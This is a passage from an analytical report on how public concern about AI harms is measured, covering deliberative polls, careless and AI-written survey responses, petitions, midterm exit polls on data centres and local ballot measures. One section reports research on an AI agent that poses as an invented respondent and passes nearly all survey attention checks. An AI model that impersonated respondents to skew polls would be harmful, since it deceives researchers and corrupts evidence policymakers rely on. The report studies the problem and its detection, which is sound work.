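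Support for rules might be lower if the cost were more definite. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo tested arguments about regulation in six countries, including China, Germany and the United States, between April and August 2024. The arguments concerned the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and ways of managing it without government. They covered privacy, misinformation, security, the replacement of workers and discrimination. In most of these areas, mentioning the costs of regulation reduced support for it more than the other arguments changed it. Polls that ask about regulation without mentioning its costs therefore probably overstate how many people would want it if they knew what they would have to give up.

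## Deliberative polls

A survey can mention the drawbacks of regulating AI, but respondents have only a few seconds to weigh them. A deliberative poll gives them hours or days. It surveys a random sample of people before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. The political scientist James Fishkin introduced the method in the 1990s, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). He now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which organised the AI forums in this section.

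### How the method works

The organisers recruit a random sample and ask everyone the same questions. They hand out a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal on the agenda. Participants discuss the proposals in groups of about ten, with a moderator who keeps to the agenda and gives no opinions. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and everyone meets to hear the answers. At the end, participants answer the original questions again. They don't have to agree, so the result is a second set of individual opinions.

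In Stanford's online version, groups meet over video and software moderates them. It manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet members to talk and intervenes when someone is uncivil.

A control group answers both surveys without taking part in the discussions. Suppose the share of participants who are very concerned about AI and jobs rises from 50% to 62%. If a large employer announced layoffs in the same weeks, the share in the control group might rise from 50% to 55%. The deliberation would then account for about 7 of the 12 points. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of three deliberative polls, could not make this comparison for one poll, which had no control group.

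Fishkin claims that the second survey shows what the whole public would think if it could consider the issue under good conditions. Most people have little reason to study a policy, since a single vote changes almost nothing. An ordinary poll therefore records many opinions formed with little effort. If a random sample studies the policy, it can stand in for everyone else.

Researchers can check parts of this claim by comparing the sample with the population and the participants with a control group. It is much harder to check whether the conditions were good, because a different briefing or panel of experts might have led the same people to different conclusions.

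Deliberation changes opinions. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a 2021 poll on climate policy with 962 participants and 661 controls, both from the same probability panel. The participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. Most changes favoured doing more about climate change, though Democrats also became more favourable to new nuclear plants.

Reading and hearing arguments may explain much of this movement. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans talk with a chatbot about policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including the climate poll. Their average opinions tended to move in the same direction as those of the original participants. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not shrink after the chatbot conversations, whereas it had shrunk by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale in the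 deliberative polls. Talking to people from the other party may have narrowed the gap in those polls, although the two sets of participants also differed in other ways.

Simulated participants cannot yet replace real ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested AI agents built from the records of people in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the panel's starting opinions or the way those opinions changed.

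### What participants in the AI forums concluded

| Forum | Participants | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US, plus 1,108 controls | Chatbots' sources, use of personal data, human-like behaviour |
| Colorado's AI law, October 2025 | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado, plus 273 and 67 controls | Algorithms in workplaces, healthcare and housing; consumer rights |
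| AI agents, November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | Which tasks to give agents, and with what safeguards |
| AI wearables, November 2025 | 319 in the US and about 250 in India, plus controls | What AI glasses may record, and who sets the rules |

The forum on generative AI, which Meta ran with the Stanford lab, is mainly of historical interest because its participants met less than a year after ChatGPT's release. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports that one of the largest shifts was over privacy. The share of US participants who opposed letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them rose from 36% to 52%. The share who wanted a chatbot to say that it is a bot in every reply fell from 34% to 19%.

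The forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, involved six companies: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to riskier uses if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. The announcement gives no before-and-after figures for these findings, so it doesn't show how much of this openness came from the deliberation.

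The Colorado forum was about a state law on algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a home. The law covers predictive algorithms rather than generative AI, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The Colorado sample had only 52 people, so its margin of error is about ±14 points even if the sample was perfectly random. The margin for the difference between Colorado and the national sample is about ±15 points, so only a very large gap between the state and the country would be reliable.

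The most detailed recent results come from the wearables forum, which Meta also organised with the lab. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked US participants whether AI glasses should always process the wearer's surroundings and determine automatically when to record.

| Glasses always on and deciding when to record | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 54.7% | 72.7% | +18.0 |
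| In the middle | 13.8% | 7.4% | −6.4 |
| Support | 18.2% | 16.0% | −2.2 |
| Don't know or no answer | 13.3% | 3.9% | −9.4 |

Opposition rose by 18 points, but support fell by only about 2. Most of the rise in opposition was matched by a fall in the share of people without a clear view. An ordinary poll might have described this public as divided or unsure, even though it leaned heavily towards opposition after people had thought about the question. The table doesn't show how individuals changed their views, so some supporters may have become opponents while some opponents became supporters.

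The participants' knowledge improved unevenly. The share who could identify what "frontier AI" means rose from 51% before the event to 79% afterwards, but the share who knew what kind of data companies use to train language models only went from 12% to 13%. Fishkin's claim depends on participants being informed, and these participants learned more about terms and arguments than about how AI works.

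Views of AI in general became more positive. The share of US participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 50% to 54% in the 2023 forum and from 38% to 47% in the wearables forum. It also rose by 1 to 12 points in all eight other countries where Meta held forums in 2023 and 2024. Some of the increase may come from people trying AI, since the share of US participants who had used a chatbot rose from 60% to 71% during the 2023 forum.

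Even informed opinion can go out of date. After deliberation, 54% of US participants saw a positive impact in 2023, but only 47% did in 2025. A legislator who relied on the 2023 forum in 2025 would have overestimated how favourable an informed public was.

### Which of the five harms the forums covered

The forums were about particular products and one law. The table shows which of the five harms appear in their published topics and findings, and in what form. A dash means no published topic is close to that harm.

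| Forum | Jobs | Children | Bills | Misinformation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | – | – | – | Which sources chatbots should use | – |
| Colorado's AI law | Algorithms that make decisions at work | – | – | – | – |
| AI agents | – | – | – | – | Approval before an agent acts |
| AI wearables | Whether glasses help people learn job skills | Rules for glasses in schools | – | – | Whether glasses record without being told to |

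The forums' topics match the public's concerns only loosely. The Colorado forum discussed how employers use algorithms, while most people who worry about AI and jobs fear that there will be fewer jobs. The agents and wearables forums discussed what users should control, which is only distantly related to AI systems resisting correction. None of the forums covered electricity bills. The lab's list of *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* includes a poll in Taiwan on information integrity, but that poll covered AI as a possible remedy for misinformation.

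Concern about a harm cannot rise in the results if the briefing leaves that harm out. Most questions in the surveys before and after deliberation are about proposals on the agenda, so there may be no question about electricity bills. Even if there were one, participants who had spent the weekend discussing AI glasses would have heard nothing new about electricity to change their answers. Their conclusions show what they think about recording, but not whether recording matters more to them than their bills.

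The survey covered some harms that were not main topics. In the 2023 forum, agreement that chatbots increase the spread of fake news changed by one point or less in Germany, Spain and the United States. It fell by 8 points in Brazil, which could be chance. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69% in the United States. That answer may have changed more because chatbots' sources were on the agenda.

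### Briefings and rankings without a discussion

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefs respondents, as a deliberative poll does, but leaves out the discussion. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, it surveyed 1,202 US adults online in July and August 2025. Each person read a short background text, then arguments for and against government regulation. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, for example in banking or hiring, to pass tests before general use.

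Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against. Between 77% and 84% found each argument for it convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against it convincing. For the first pair, the shares were 83% and 60%, so at least 43% found both arguments convincing. As with ratings of concern, people could approve of everything. Only the final question made them choose, and 79% favoured the tests while 20% opposed them.

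The survey did not measure opinion on the tests before the briefing, so it cannot show what the briefing changed. The researchers could find out by giving a random half of the sample the proposal without the briefing or arguments. The sample also came from opt-in panels, with a response rate of 7.9%.

The background text covered misinformation, fake videos, bias, stolen data and some experts' fear that AI programs could become impossible to control. It did not mention children, household bills or AI replacing workers, and it discussed jobs mainly as an area where AI makes decisions. The 79% is therefore good evidence that people support testing, but weak evidence about which of the five harms they want tests to prevent.

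The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let the public help write the list. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a two-week exercise with OpenAI in June 2023 that asked 1,000 Americans what they wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". Participants chose between pairs of statements that answered this question, and could add their own. The final list had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants.

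The five highest-ranked statements all came from participants. If authorship made no difference, the chance of that would be about 0.3%. The organisers' list seems to have missed or badly worded some of what people cared about. Participants' statements may also have ranked highly partly because statements added later had fewer votes, which makes extreme scores more likely.

The project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. Misuse, which included misinformation and hate speech, was the highest-ranked type of risk. The preference for governance may come partly from the method. A question about "making AI safe" prompts people to suggest remedies, and broad statements do well in paired comparisons because people with different worries can agree with them. The statement "That it is used to help (not hurt) people" ranked fourth, and a person worried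 about any of the five harms could have chosen it.

The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. This made the results more useful to OpenAI, which had agreed to consider and respond to them. But it also meant the exercise could not show how many people would rather stop AI development than make it safer.

### A talk at Harvard

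*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how audience members at a public event at Harvard University in March 2026 answered the same questions before and after a talk. The speaker, Machine Intelligence Research Institute president Nate Soares, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, drawing on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments in a conversation with Soares, and the audience asked questions.

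The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change in opinion. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the next possible median above 50% was 70%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The mean rose by about 6 points.

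The audience put the risk of AI catastrophe at 70% after hearing the arguments, but this doesn't show that the public would do the same, because the audience was not a random sample. It had already put the risk at 50% before the talk, while the median among AI researchers in a 2023 survey was 5%. Some 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. These comparisons are rough, since the question at Harvard was based on the assumption that companies would proceed without interference, and AI had advanced a good deal by 2026. But people who attend an evening talk on extinction are likely to take the idea more seriously than most.

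The size of the change can't be generalized to the public either. The average estimate rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject and fell by 4 among the 10 who called themselves experts. A random sample would contain many more newcomers, so its average might have changed more than the Harvard audience's did. It would also include people who would never choose to attend such a talk and might find the argument absurd. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the results because they didn't complete both surveys or the researchers couldn't match their answers.

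Without a control group, the cause of the change is uncertain. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had an hour to think about a question they had answered quickly the first time. A control group could test this by answering both surveys an hour apart without hearing the talk. News is less likely to explain the change here than in a deliberative poll, where weeks can pass between surveys.

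A control group that heard nothing would not rule out social pressure, a problem Kestin and Soares acknowledge. People may give a higher estimate, even anonymously, just after listening to a speaker who clearly believes it. Testing for that would require a second, randomly chosen audience that heard an equally persuasive speaker argue the opposite.

The Harvard audience became more worried about AI, while Meta's participants became more positive about it. These results are compatible because the two groups differed and had considered different topics. A random sample could plausibly become more worried or more positive, depending on whether its members spent their time on extinction or on chatbots and glasses.

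### Objections to deliberative polls

Whoever writes the briefing can influence the result, and organisers usually respond by having outsiders check it. For the agents forum, academics and non-profit organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed the materials for balance and accuracy. Participants can also question experts who disagree. These safeguards work better for the arguments about each proposal than for the choice of proposals. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the forum's guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants could say in a discussion that they would prefer companies not to release agents yet, but the forum was not designed to measure that view. Organisers could reduce this problem by first letting people add and rank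 topics, as the Collective Intelligence Project did, and then writing a briefing on the highest-ranked ones.

In the wearables forum, 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

Company sponsorship strengthens the objection about the agenda. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, and the Stanford lab presents the agents forum as a way for companies to develop products that respond to public opinion. The results don't look designed to please the sponsor, since Meta sells AI glasses and its own forum found growing opposition to glasses that record on their own. Sponsorship probably affects the choice of questions more than the answers. A company that makes AI products has more reason to ask how people want to use them than whether data centres should get cheap electricity.

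Many people drop out before the second survey. For the 2023 forum, YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels. About a third were interested in taking part, and 39% of those invited took part. At that rate, inviting everyone who was interested would have brought in only about 13% of the people interviewed (0.335 × 0.389). In an Indian forum on AI described by the World Association for Public Opinion Research (WAPOR), 271 of the 570 people in the participant and control groups completed the final survey.

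Organisers reply that they weight the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and that participants resemble the control group. In the wearables forum, the two groups had similar views before the event on all but two proposals. This supports the claim that the deliberation caused the changes. It is weaker evidence that the participants represent the public, because in the 2023 forum the controls had also said they wanted to take part. Both groups would therefore leave out people who distrust AI too much to spend a weekend on a platform that AI moderates.

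Officials answer to voters who have not deliberated, even if the forum is fair and the sample is good. The philosopher Cristina Lafont asks what becomes of the people left out, many of whom will disagree with the result if deliberation changes opinions much. Fishkin and his colleagues reply that the sample shows what those people would think under good conditions, and that news coverage can pass on the participants' reasons. They also propose using automated moderators so that far more people can deliberate.

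The first reply won't help a legislator much if voters punish her for supporting something they would have favoured after a weekend of study. Involving more people is more promising, although discussion is expensive even with software. Surveys that include a briefing are easier to expand to more people. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* describes surveys of nearly 20,000 people in competitive US states and districts in 2026, part of a series that covers AI among other topics.

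Colorado shows that a deliberative poll may have little influence on officials' decisions. In October 2025, the month of the Stanford forum, Governor Jared Polis set up a working group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts to rework the state's AI law. According to Clark Hill's *CO Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial CO AI Act* (2026), the group met behind closed doors and agreed on a plan in March 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the new act no longer requires organisations that use AI for important decisions to complete long impact assessments. The act also relies on existing discrimination laws instead of a separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Within a year of the forum, Colorado had replaced much of the law that the forum's participants had studied.

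## Whether reported concern is held and acted on

Some voters say that AI will probably end humanity but don't list it among the issues that matter most to them. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% listed AI among their top two issues. One voter in four thought extinction was likely but did not list AI, which means that about 2% did both.

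| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two issues (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Because the published figures are rounded, the first share could be from 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, almost nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction named two other issues.

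People can be frightened of AI and still put rent and health care first, so it is too strong to say these voters "don't care." But rent wouldn't matter if humanity went extinct, so the result needs explaining.

Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger seems theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives. The poll offers some support for this, because voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. If Jain is right, people who expect extinction within ten years should rank AI higher than people who expect it in a century. A pollster could check this by asking people when they expect it.

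Other voters may think no law could stop the danger, which would give them little reason to name AI when a pollster asks about political issues. Some may also say "likely" when they mean only that they can't rule extinction out. Asking for a percentage would separate those who mean 5% from those who mean 60%. The remaining possibilities are that voters made up an answer on the spot or did not try to answer truthfully. Either would also affect other results, including the 73% in Quinnipiac's September poll who were concerned about human survival.

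### Opinions made up on the spot

People usually answer a question even if they have never thought about the subject. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that many survey answers are of this kind, and called them "non-attitudes". His evidence came from interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. People's 1956 answers on whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business predicted their 1958 and 1960 answers about equally well. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well. Converse concluded that some people had a fixed view and the rest were answering almost at random.

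An invented example shows how the test would work for AI. Suppose 10% of voters firmly believe that extinction is likely, 56% firmly believe that it isn't, and 34% choose at random. Half of the guessers say "likely", so the poll reports 10 + 17 = 27%. A second poll of the same people also reports 27%, but only 18.5 of the original 27 points, or 69%, come from people who said "likely" both times (the 10 who believe it and half of the 17 who guessed). In a third interview, 69% of the original group would again say "likely", because the guessers choose at random each time. If the 69% agreement in the second poll came instead from people really changing their minds at a steady rate, only about 51% of the original group would say "likely" in the third.

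A single poll can't show whether people stay concerned or act on their concern. Overall responses to Pew Research Center's tracking question have been flat since 2023, but many individuals could still have changed their answers every year.

In the 1970s, another political scientist, Christopher Achen, pointed out a weakness in the test. People with steady opinions can also give unsteady answers if the question is vague. Someone who always puts the chance of extinction at about 30% might call that "likely" one month and "unlikely" the next. Pollsters therefore need to ask precise questions, or several questions about the same belief, in repeated interviews before they can say that someone has no opinion. They could run such a test cheaply, since they already interview the same people many times in panels like Pew's.

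### Careless and insincere answers

Someone with a non-attitude may be trying to answer honestly, but other respondents in opt-in panels want only the reward and click through the questions as quickly as they can. Pew Research Center measured this problem with trap questions, to which the true answer is almost certainly no. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports on a November 2024 survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents.

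| Claim | Share who said yes |
|---|---|
| Visited the International Space Station | 10% |
| Received payments from the US Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920 | 9% |
| Served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which only two exist | 8% |
| Used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew invented | 6% |
| At least one of the four | 18% |

These respondents also distort results for particular groups, because they often misstate who they are. In another opt-in survey by Pew Research Center, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, though the true share rounds to zero. If an opt-in poll finds that young people are unusually afraid of AI, some of that result may come from respondents who are neither young nor afraid.

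Careless answers could produce the pattern in The Argument's poll. Someone who says yes to everything will call extinction likely, but can pick only two issues from a list. If the list has 15 issues and he picks at random, he has about a 13% chance of including AI.

In Mercer's survey, 7% of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions. If The Argument's sample contained the same share of such people and all of them called extinction likely, the figure would fall from 27% for the whole sample to about 22% for everyone else (20 ÷ 93). If the share were 18%, as with the trap questions, it would fall to 11% (9 ÷ 82). The 18% case is extreme, since many people who fail one trap question don't agree with everything. Careless answers could account for some of the 27%, but probably not most of it.

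Only some kinds of screening help. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the share who said yes to 10 or more questions from 7% to 1%. Political campaigns often match respondents to voter records instead, but the share among matched respondents was 12%. People who refused to give Pew a name and address, and so could not be matched, were more honest than those who agreed.

### Answers written by AI

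Respondents can also have AI answer for them. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that took surveys while posing consistently as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the attention checks that pollsters use to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood warns that someone could use such agents to manipulate a poll's results.

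The experiment shows what is possible, but Westwood acknowledges that nobody has precisely measured how often it happens. In the 2024 survey, Pew classed only 1% of written answers as probably from AI, though Mercer notes that it may have missed subtler ones. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in a reply to Westwood that the warnings overstate the threat and confuse separate risks. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it, so they have some interest in the conclusion. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a separate study, which found that they are not yet doing so. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific. Natalia Pinzón, who was not involved, called the study rigorous but thought the wider problem included organised fraud by people, sometimes with AI's help. The Association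 for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes work by the psychologist Litman, who likewise found that apparent bots were often people in other countries answering surveys for money.

*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing tools easily spotted simple AI use but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. Combining several behavioural clues improved detection. Experiments in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) suggest that asking people not to use AI has limited effect.

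In polls about AI harms, open-ended questions are probably the most vulnerable to AI-generated answers. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34% admitted using AI to answer open-ended questions. A chatbot asked to name a worry about AI will probably produce a well-known one, such as misinformation or job loss, so the coded results will partly reflect its training data. Probability panels are largely immune to paid fraud, so a surprising result from an opt-in panel is worth checking against one.

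### Who signs a petition

Researchers can also test whether people mean what they tell pollsters by giving them a chance to act on it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The survey first asked about automation, AI and jobs, and 66% of respondents expected AI to reduce employment.

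The researchers then randomly assigned people to read an invented politician's statement or nothing. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote AI, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Respondents next said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. At the end of the survey, a link took them to the petition they had chosen.

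| Statement | Respondents | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,304 | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2,773 | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 2,691 | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 2,650 | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want government action but no more willing to sign. The balanced statement also increased demand for government action, but it made people less willing to sign. Support for a policy can therefore rise while willingness to act on it falls, and a campaign that increases support in polls may not bring in more signatures.

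Across all the groups, about 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% of the sample did.

The petitions that people chose in the survey also differed from the ones they signed. Among those who had read no statement, 17% chose the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. But 52% of the signatures were on the balanced petition, 36% on the pessimistic one and 12% on the optimistic one. The statements may explain part of the shift, since they moved some people towards the balanced petition.

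The gap between 43% and 3% doesn't prove that the other 40% were insincere. To sign, they had to follow a link to another website after a long survey, and some may not have wanted to put their names to a political cause in public. Battiston and colleagues tried to reduce that worry by adding about 30 fake signatures to each petition. They could not link signatures to individual answers, so the study can't show whether the most worried people were the ones who signed, or whether the statements affected signing. The effects in the table are on stated willingness.

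About two months later, the researchers interviewed 2,991 of the respondents again. The statements no longer had any detectable effect on what people wanted from government. About half said they had become or would become politically active on the subject, mostly by talking about it with family, friends and colleagues.

### What voters told exit pollsters

The November 2026 midterm elections offered a larger test, as several pollsters asked voters how much AI, or the data centres that run it, had affected their vote. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects many of the results.

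| Poll | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, first half of sample | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote at all | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were crucial | About 25% |
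| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial factor | 23% |
| TrueDot, whole sample | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |

Both TrueDot halves came from the same late-October survey of 1,952 registered voters, which OpenAI paid for. The first half was asked how much candidates' positions had influenced them. The second half was first asked whether the positions had influenced them at all, and only those who said yes were asked how much. With about 976 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference is about ±4 points, so the 24-point gap comes from the wording. Many people who say an issue had some influence when asked "how much" will say it had none when first asked whether it had any.

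OpenAI has an interest in finding that few voters cared about data centres, but random assignment makes the wording effect hard to dismiss, and the 3% figure has independent support. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% also called AI data centres the most important issue. The NBC exit poll and the much larger AP Voter Poll, which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, also have similar results when only the strongest answer is counted. These results fit the pattern in the earlier Gallup and AP-NORC figures, which ranged from 1% to 35%.

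For comparison, 90% of voters in the NBC exit poll called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. About four in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll called the economy the most important issue facing the country, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026).

Christian Britschgi argues in Reason that the 3% understates the issue because voters mainly object to data centres for raising electricity prices, and many of those voters will have named the cost of living instead. That is plausible, but as with Gallup's categories, the poll can't show how many of them had data centres in mind.

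### Whether opposition moved votes

Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reports that 47% of respondents to a pre-election survey in October said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed data centres. Such answers are weak predictions of how people will vote, because respondents who like a position can easily say it would win them over even if they have always voted for the same party.

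The exit polls suggest that party loyalty often outweighed opposition to data centres. About 76% of voters in the CBS News poll opposed a data centre in their community, including 62% of Republicans. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents voted for Democrats, but Republican opponents still voted mainly for Republicans. Their opposition may be sincere, but for most it didn't change their choice of candidate.

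Other evidence about the candidates is contradictory. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned against data centres. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counts 13 "AI boosters" among 15 defeated House Republicans, but that share has to be compared with the share among Republicans who kept their seats, because the party's members of Congress already leaned towards supporting data centres. Reason, however, reports that Democrats who mentioned data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had also turned against data centres and the subject no longer set candidates apart.

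Groups with a stake in the issue published polls on both sides. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a poll for Climate Power, which campaigns on climate change, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. This is compatible with OpenAI's 3%, because a party can be far ahead on an issue that decides few votes.

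### Local votes on data centres

People voted directly on data centres in 47 local measures across ten states on 3 November, according to Lundry, who built a website to track them. The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Reason reported a similar result, with 41 measures and two defeats, and presumably used a different definition.

The 73% is close to the 76% opposition in the exit polls, so people seem to vote on this subject much as they tell pollsters they feel. The match is imperfect evidence, because the places that held votes were not a random sample. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, residents had to gather signatures to get the council's rezoning of about 546 acres onto the ballot, which they would be unlikely to do in a town that welcomed the project.

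| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restricting |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General rules on how to approve development | 5 | 51% |

The last row covers measures that don't mention data centres, such as a requirement for a public vote on large developments. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected one of these, an independent review of large industrial projects, by about 75% to 25%. Only 430 people voted there, and without Harwood the average is 57%. Five measures are too few for a firm conclusion. But the difference matters for AI policy because most proposals to make AI safer are procedures, such as tests before release, and strong opposition to a building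 doesn't guarantee equally strong support for a procedure.

### Bundled motives and harms without a ballot

People worried about their water supply and people who want to slow AI down can both vote against a data centre, so the vote doesn't show which harm they had in mind. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. Some voters may have been objecting to their local council. In Wilmington, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. In the TrueDot poll, 28% said that feeling "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves.

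Petitions have the same problem. Battiston and colleagues' balanced petition supported both promoting AI and protecting workers, so a signature doesn't show which of the two mattered more to the signer.

Conduct is also better evidence of concern about harms that people can do something about. A town can vote on a data centre, but not on whether a company's AI system will resist correction or whether someone in another country makes fake videos. A mother worried about chatbots may take away her daughter's phone, but pollsters don't record that. A legislator who judged priorities by ballots alone would conclude that the public worries mainly about utility bills and water, and would see little concern about loss of control.

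Inaction is weak evidence that people don't care, because voters in The Argument's poll who expected extinction but felt powerless would be just as likely to do nothing as those who had never really believed it.

A fairer test would give people the same opportunity to act on every harm. Researchers could offer each respondent five petitions in random order, one each on jobs, children's safety, electricity bills, misinformation and loss of control, and let them sign only one. They could also let respondents give part of their survey payment to a charity working on one of these harms. Giving each respondent a separate link would let the researchers compare what people signed or gave with how worried they had said they were.

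## How policymakers could misread aggregate concern

Few legislators will see data that links each person's worries to what that person signed or gave. They are more likely to see one figure in a briefing note, such as the 69% of British adults in *UK Compass* (a survey of 2,774 people) who are concerned about the future of AI. Even an accurate figure can lead to a bad decision, because publics with very different worries can produce the same number.

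### Two publics with the same 70%

Two hypothetical countries have 10 million adults each, and in both, 70% of adults tell pollsters they are concerned about AI. Most of the concerned adults in the "jobs country" are thinking of jobs, and most of those in the "control country" are thinking of loss of control.

| Main worry | Jobs country | Control country |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 50% | 10% |
| Loss of control | 10% | 50% |
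| Another harm | 10% | 10% |
| All concerned adults | 70% | 70% |

Both governments respond to the 70% by spending $100 million on AI safety. The money pays for tests of advanced AI systems before release and for research on keeping such systems correctable. This addresses the main worry of 5 million of the 7 million concerned adults in the control country (71%) and 1 million of the 7 million in the jobs country (14%). A payroll clerk in the jobs country gains no job security from the tests, since a system that passes all of them can still do her work, and her employer may be quicker to buy a system that has passed.

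Suppose the spending works, and half the people whose main worry was loss of control stop being concerned. The total falls from 70% to 45% in the control country, but only to 65% in the jobs country. A minister in the jobs country who watches only the total might wrongly conclude that safety spending has failed, or that the public wants more of it.

Dividing the money according to how many people share each worry wouldn't solve the problem, because that number doesn't show what it would cost to address the worry. The jobs country would spend about $71 million on the 5 million people who worry most about jobs, or $14 each, which would retrain hardly anyone. Tests of a few companies' systems, by contrast, can protect everybody at once.

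Advanced AI could also be equally likely to escape control in both countries, in which case the tests would prevent as much harm in the jobs country as in the control country. That may give the jobs country's minister a good reason to pay for the tests, but the reason is separate from the 70% figure.

### Concern, priority and indifference

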